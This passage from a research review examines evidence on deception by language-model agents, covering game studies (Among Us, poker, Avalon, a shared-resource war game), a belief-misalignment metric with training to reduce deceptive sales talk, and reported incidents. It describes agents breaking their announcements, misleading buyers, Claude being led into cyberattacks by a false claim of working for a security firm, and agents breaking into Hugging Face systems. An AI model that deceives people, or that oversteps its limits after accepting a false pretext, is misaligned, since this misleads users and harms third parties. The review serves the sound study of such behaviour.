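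This failure shows weak perception, not a missing concept of deception. The models were the same in both conditions, and they stalked victims and avoided witnesses when they knew where people were. Killing somebody in the game doesn't require deception, yet the impostors could no longer do it. Crewmates with only a first-person view had similar trouble finding their way and completing their tasks, which involve no deception.

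The players still needed the images, since the full text description alone was not enough for workable play. But the researchers described in words much of what the players needed to know about their surroundings. The experiment therefore shows that models can act deceptively in a shared space with this help, but not that they learned what deception is by perceiving that space. Impostors given only the rules and their role won about as often as those also given worked examples of deceptive tactics, as one would expect if the models already knew such tactics from text.

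### Remembering an opponent

A model that already has the concept of deception can still learn from other players. *Readable Minds* (2026) reports a poker experiment that varied whether language-model agents could remember earlier hands and whether they had expert knowledge of the game. Only agents with memory came to predict their opponents and to base deception on those predictions. Agents without expert knowledge modelled opponents just as deeply, but their deception was less precise.

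The importance of memory is unsurprising, since an agent that cannot remember an opponent's past play has little to build a model of that opponent from. But the result helps distinguish learning what a bluff is from learning how a particular opponent plays, both of which interaction might teach. A player can know what a bluff is from books and still need to watch Anna play before knowing whether she folds when somebody raises the bet. Twenty experiments with language models can show that agents learn about their opponents by playing, but not that they learned what bluffing is that way.

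An agent can also have a concept without using it. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a task in which an agent can influence another participant with its movements and expressions. In one condition, the agent acts on its own preferences and approaches the box with the reward. In the other, the researchers make it represent what the participant believes and try to change that belief, and it then gives misleading cues when it competes with the participant. Because the researchers build in the reasoning that deception needs, the second condition can show that an agent is able to mislead when directed to think about beliefs, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

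### Announcements that agents did not follow

Some researchers avoid the problem of judging words by comparing what an agent announces with what it does next. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) does this in a game where twenty copies of a language model, GPT-5 mini, manage a shared natural resource while building up industry and armies for up to 40 turns. They can attack their neighbours, but if they use up the resource, everyone loses. Before each turn, an agent may announce whether it will attack and whom.

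The agents' actions did not match 44 per cent of their earlier announcements when nothing in the instructions permitted lying, and 65 per cent when the instructions explicitly allowed it. Bhandary and colleagues sorted the mismatches into three kinds.

| | Announced | Did | Share without permission | Share with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | An attack | No attack | About 25% | About 30% |
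| Diversion | An attack on one neighbour | Attacked another | 17% | 34% |
| Backstab | No attack | An attack | 2% or less | 2% or less |

The paper counts all of these as lies, but an agent may also have changed its mind. For example, it might sincerely announce an attack on a weak neighbour, then sensibly call it off when the neighbour builds a larger army. The paper would count this as a bluff, so the 44 per cent figure mixes lies with changes of plan.

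The increase to 65 per cent is harder to explain this way. Permission to lie gives an agent no new information about its neighbours, so it shouldn't make sincere plans fail much more often. At least some of the extra mismatches were probably deliberate. But they came after the researchers had raised the subject of lying, so they are weaker evidence that deception arises without instruction. Researchers could measure that by asking each agent privately for its plan when it makes its announcement.

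Agents rarely promised peace and then attacked. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that the agents may have feared retaliation or picked up the habit from their training. The rate of such attacks is a share of all announcements, not just peaceful ones, so it may also be low because the agents seldom promised peace.

When agents had a record of how truthful their neighbours had been, the overall rate of mismatches was almost unchanged, but backstabbing became rarer still. The record also helped the group survive, as no runs ended with the resource exhausted, compared with 13 per cent without it. A reputation can thus be useful to listeners even if it doesn't make speakers more honest. The agents had only limited reason to protect their reputations, because each game was short and nothing they learned carried over to the next.

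The researchers also deceived the agents by telling them that green energy would restore the shared resource, when it could only slow its decline. In a further experiment, they showed some agents how much of the resource was left. These agents could in principle have compared the figure with what they had been told, which is the kind of check that a shared world allows. The check would have been difficult, because twenty agents were using the resource at once and it could shrink even if green energy restored part of it. The paper reports how the figure affected fighting and consumption, but not whether any agent began to doubt what it had been told about green energy.

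According to the paper's introduction, agents lied less when they could see the figure, but in the results the rate stayed between 65 and 70 per cent. The kind of mismatch changed, with more bluffs and fewer diversions. When the resource was plentiful, agents that could see this also used more of it.

### Measuring what the listener ends up believing

A truthful statement can mislead, and a vague one can be harmless, so Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measured deception by its effect on the listener. They call their measure belief misalignment. In one of their four tasks, a seller who knows the features of a house tries to persuade a buyer to come and see it. A language model estimates what the buyer believes about each feature before and after the conversation. Before the researchers rescale it,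 the measure is

*M* = (*E*(after) − *E*(before)) / *n*

where *E* is the total distance between the buyer's beliefs and the facts, and *n* is the number of statements the seller has made.

Suppose a house has no garage, stands on a quiet street and has an old roof. The buyer starts by giving a 50 per cent chance to each of a garage, a quiet street and a new roof, so her error is 0.5 on each, or 1.5 in total. The seller says there is a garage, and she becomes 90 per cent sure of it. Her error on the garage rises to 0.9 and her total error to 1.9, which gives a misalignment of 0.4.

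If the seller then truthfully says that the street is quiet, and she becomes 90 per cent sure of that too, her total error falls back to 1.5. The misalignment for the whole conversation is now zero, although she still believes in a garage that doesn't exist. The measure can therefore miss a lie if the speaker also tells enough truths.

One advantage of this measure, though, is that it would count Mary's answer about Valentino's illness as deceptive if John concluded from it that she hadn't seen Valentino. It also agreed with people's judgements of deception better than the four other measures that Abdulhai and colleagues tried, with a correlation of 0.79 over 60 conversations. But like the functional definitions of deception, it leaves out what the speaker believed, so a seller who had misread the description of the house would get the same score as a liar.

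Across the four tasks, a judging model classed about 26 per cent of statements as deceptive, even though the instructions didn't ask for deception. Further training to follow instructions had mixed effects. In a task about nutrition advice, the smaller Llama model's misalignment score fell from 0.44 to 0.13 after such training. In a task about selling a house, its score rose from 0.37 to 0.49, and the larger model's rose from 0.20 to 0.67. The models seem to have become better at whatever each task called for, since one would expect a general rule against misleading people to help in both tasks.

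Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the smaller Llama model by rewarding it over whole conversations about houses, with a penalty for leaving the buyer misinformed. Its misalignment score fell to 0.11, 77.6 per cent below that of the version trained only to follow instructions. Its average reward for the sales task was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though both figures varied widely between conversations. Asking for honesty was less reliable, and a larger Llama model instructed to be truthful had a misalignment score of 0.75.

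This is some of the best evidence that interaction can change how a language model treats its listeners, because the researchers compared versions of the same model. But they report the improvement only for the house task. The trained model may have learned to give buyers true beliefs, or it may have learned which descriptions of a house avoid the penalty. The researchers could test this by having it sell a used car, or sell to a distrustful buyer who takes every claim as a sign of the opposite. A model that aims at true beliefs should speak differently to that buyer.

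### Recognising liars beyond the game

Winning as an impostor in Among Us shows only that an agent can mislead players in that game, and the same agent can still be poor at spotting impostors. Milkowski and Weninger cite earlier research on the game which found that models trained to reason were often better at producing deception than at detecting it.

Saad and colleagues trained a model to detect deceivers. They used Avalon, a game in which two evil players try to sabotage missions without being identified by three good ones. Language models wrote the dialogue for 250 games, following instructions about which of 37 tactics each player should use. Some good players made honest mistakes and some evil players lied, so false statements came from both sides. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on these games and on written reasoning about who was evil and what the suspects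 wanted others to believe.

On 25 new games, the best version of the trained model named both evil players in 18. Claude Opus 5.5 also did so in 18, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14. Guessing would succeed about one time in six. The trained model had never played Avalon against anyone. It learned from written records and then from rewards for correct judgements about them, so its success fits the text view better than the view that a learner must take part.

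The results were less clear on 20 games that people had played. Every trained version did better than the untrained model at judging players round by round, but not all did better at naming exactly the right players at the end. Artificial dialogue may contain regularities that people's speech lacks. The scores measure whether the model can identify the evil players, not whether it can tell if a particular false statement was a lie or a mistake. Saad and colleagues did not test the model outside Avalon.

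Real incidents suggest that models often fail to recognise deception outside games. Saad and colleagues describe a case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which Claude carried out cyberattacks after the attackers told it that it worked for a legitimate security company and was running defensive tests. They also cite OpenAI's 2026 report on an incident in which its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They say this incident shows that agents do not reliably distrust goals that a deceptive agent passes on to them.

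Nobody assigned the agents a traitor's role in the Hugging Face case, so it is closer to ordinary life than a round of Among Us. But a break-in is not in itself a lie, and to show that an agent lied, investigators would have to know what it told others and what it believed at the time.

Games are also poorly suited to teaching an agent why lying is wrong. Everyone who plays Among Us expects the impostors to lie, much as Carson's hardened negotiators expect false prices from each other. An impostor who invents an alibi is playing by the rules and betrays no one's trust. An agent could therefore become a perfect impostor without learning that lies usually give people grounds for complaint.

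A better test would include lies that the game does not permit. Suppose Anna, playing an impostor, falsely tells Ben she was in the storage room, and after the game she lies to him about the final score to win a bet. She means him to believe both false statements, and both may benefit her. An agent that understands the norm should excuse the alibi and object to the lie about the score, even if it has never encountered a bet on a game.
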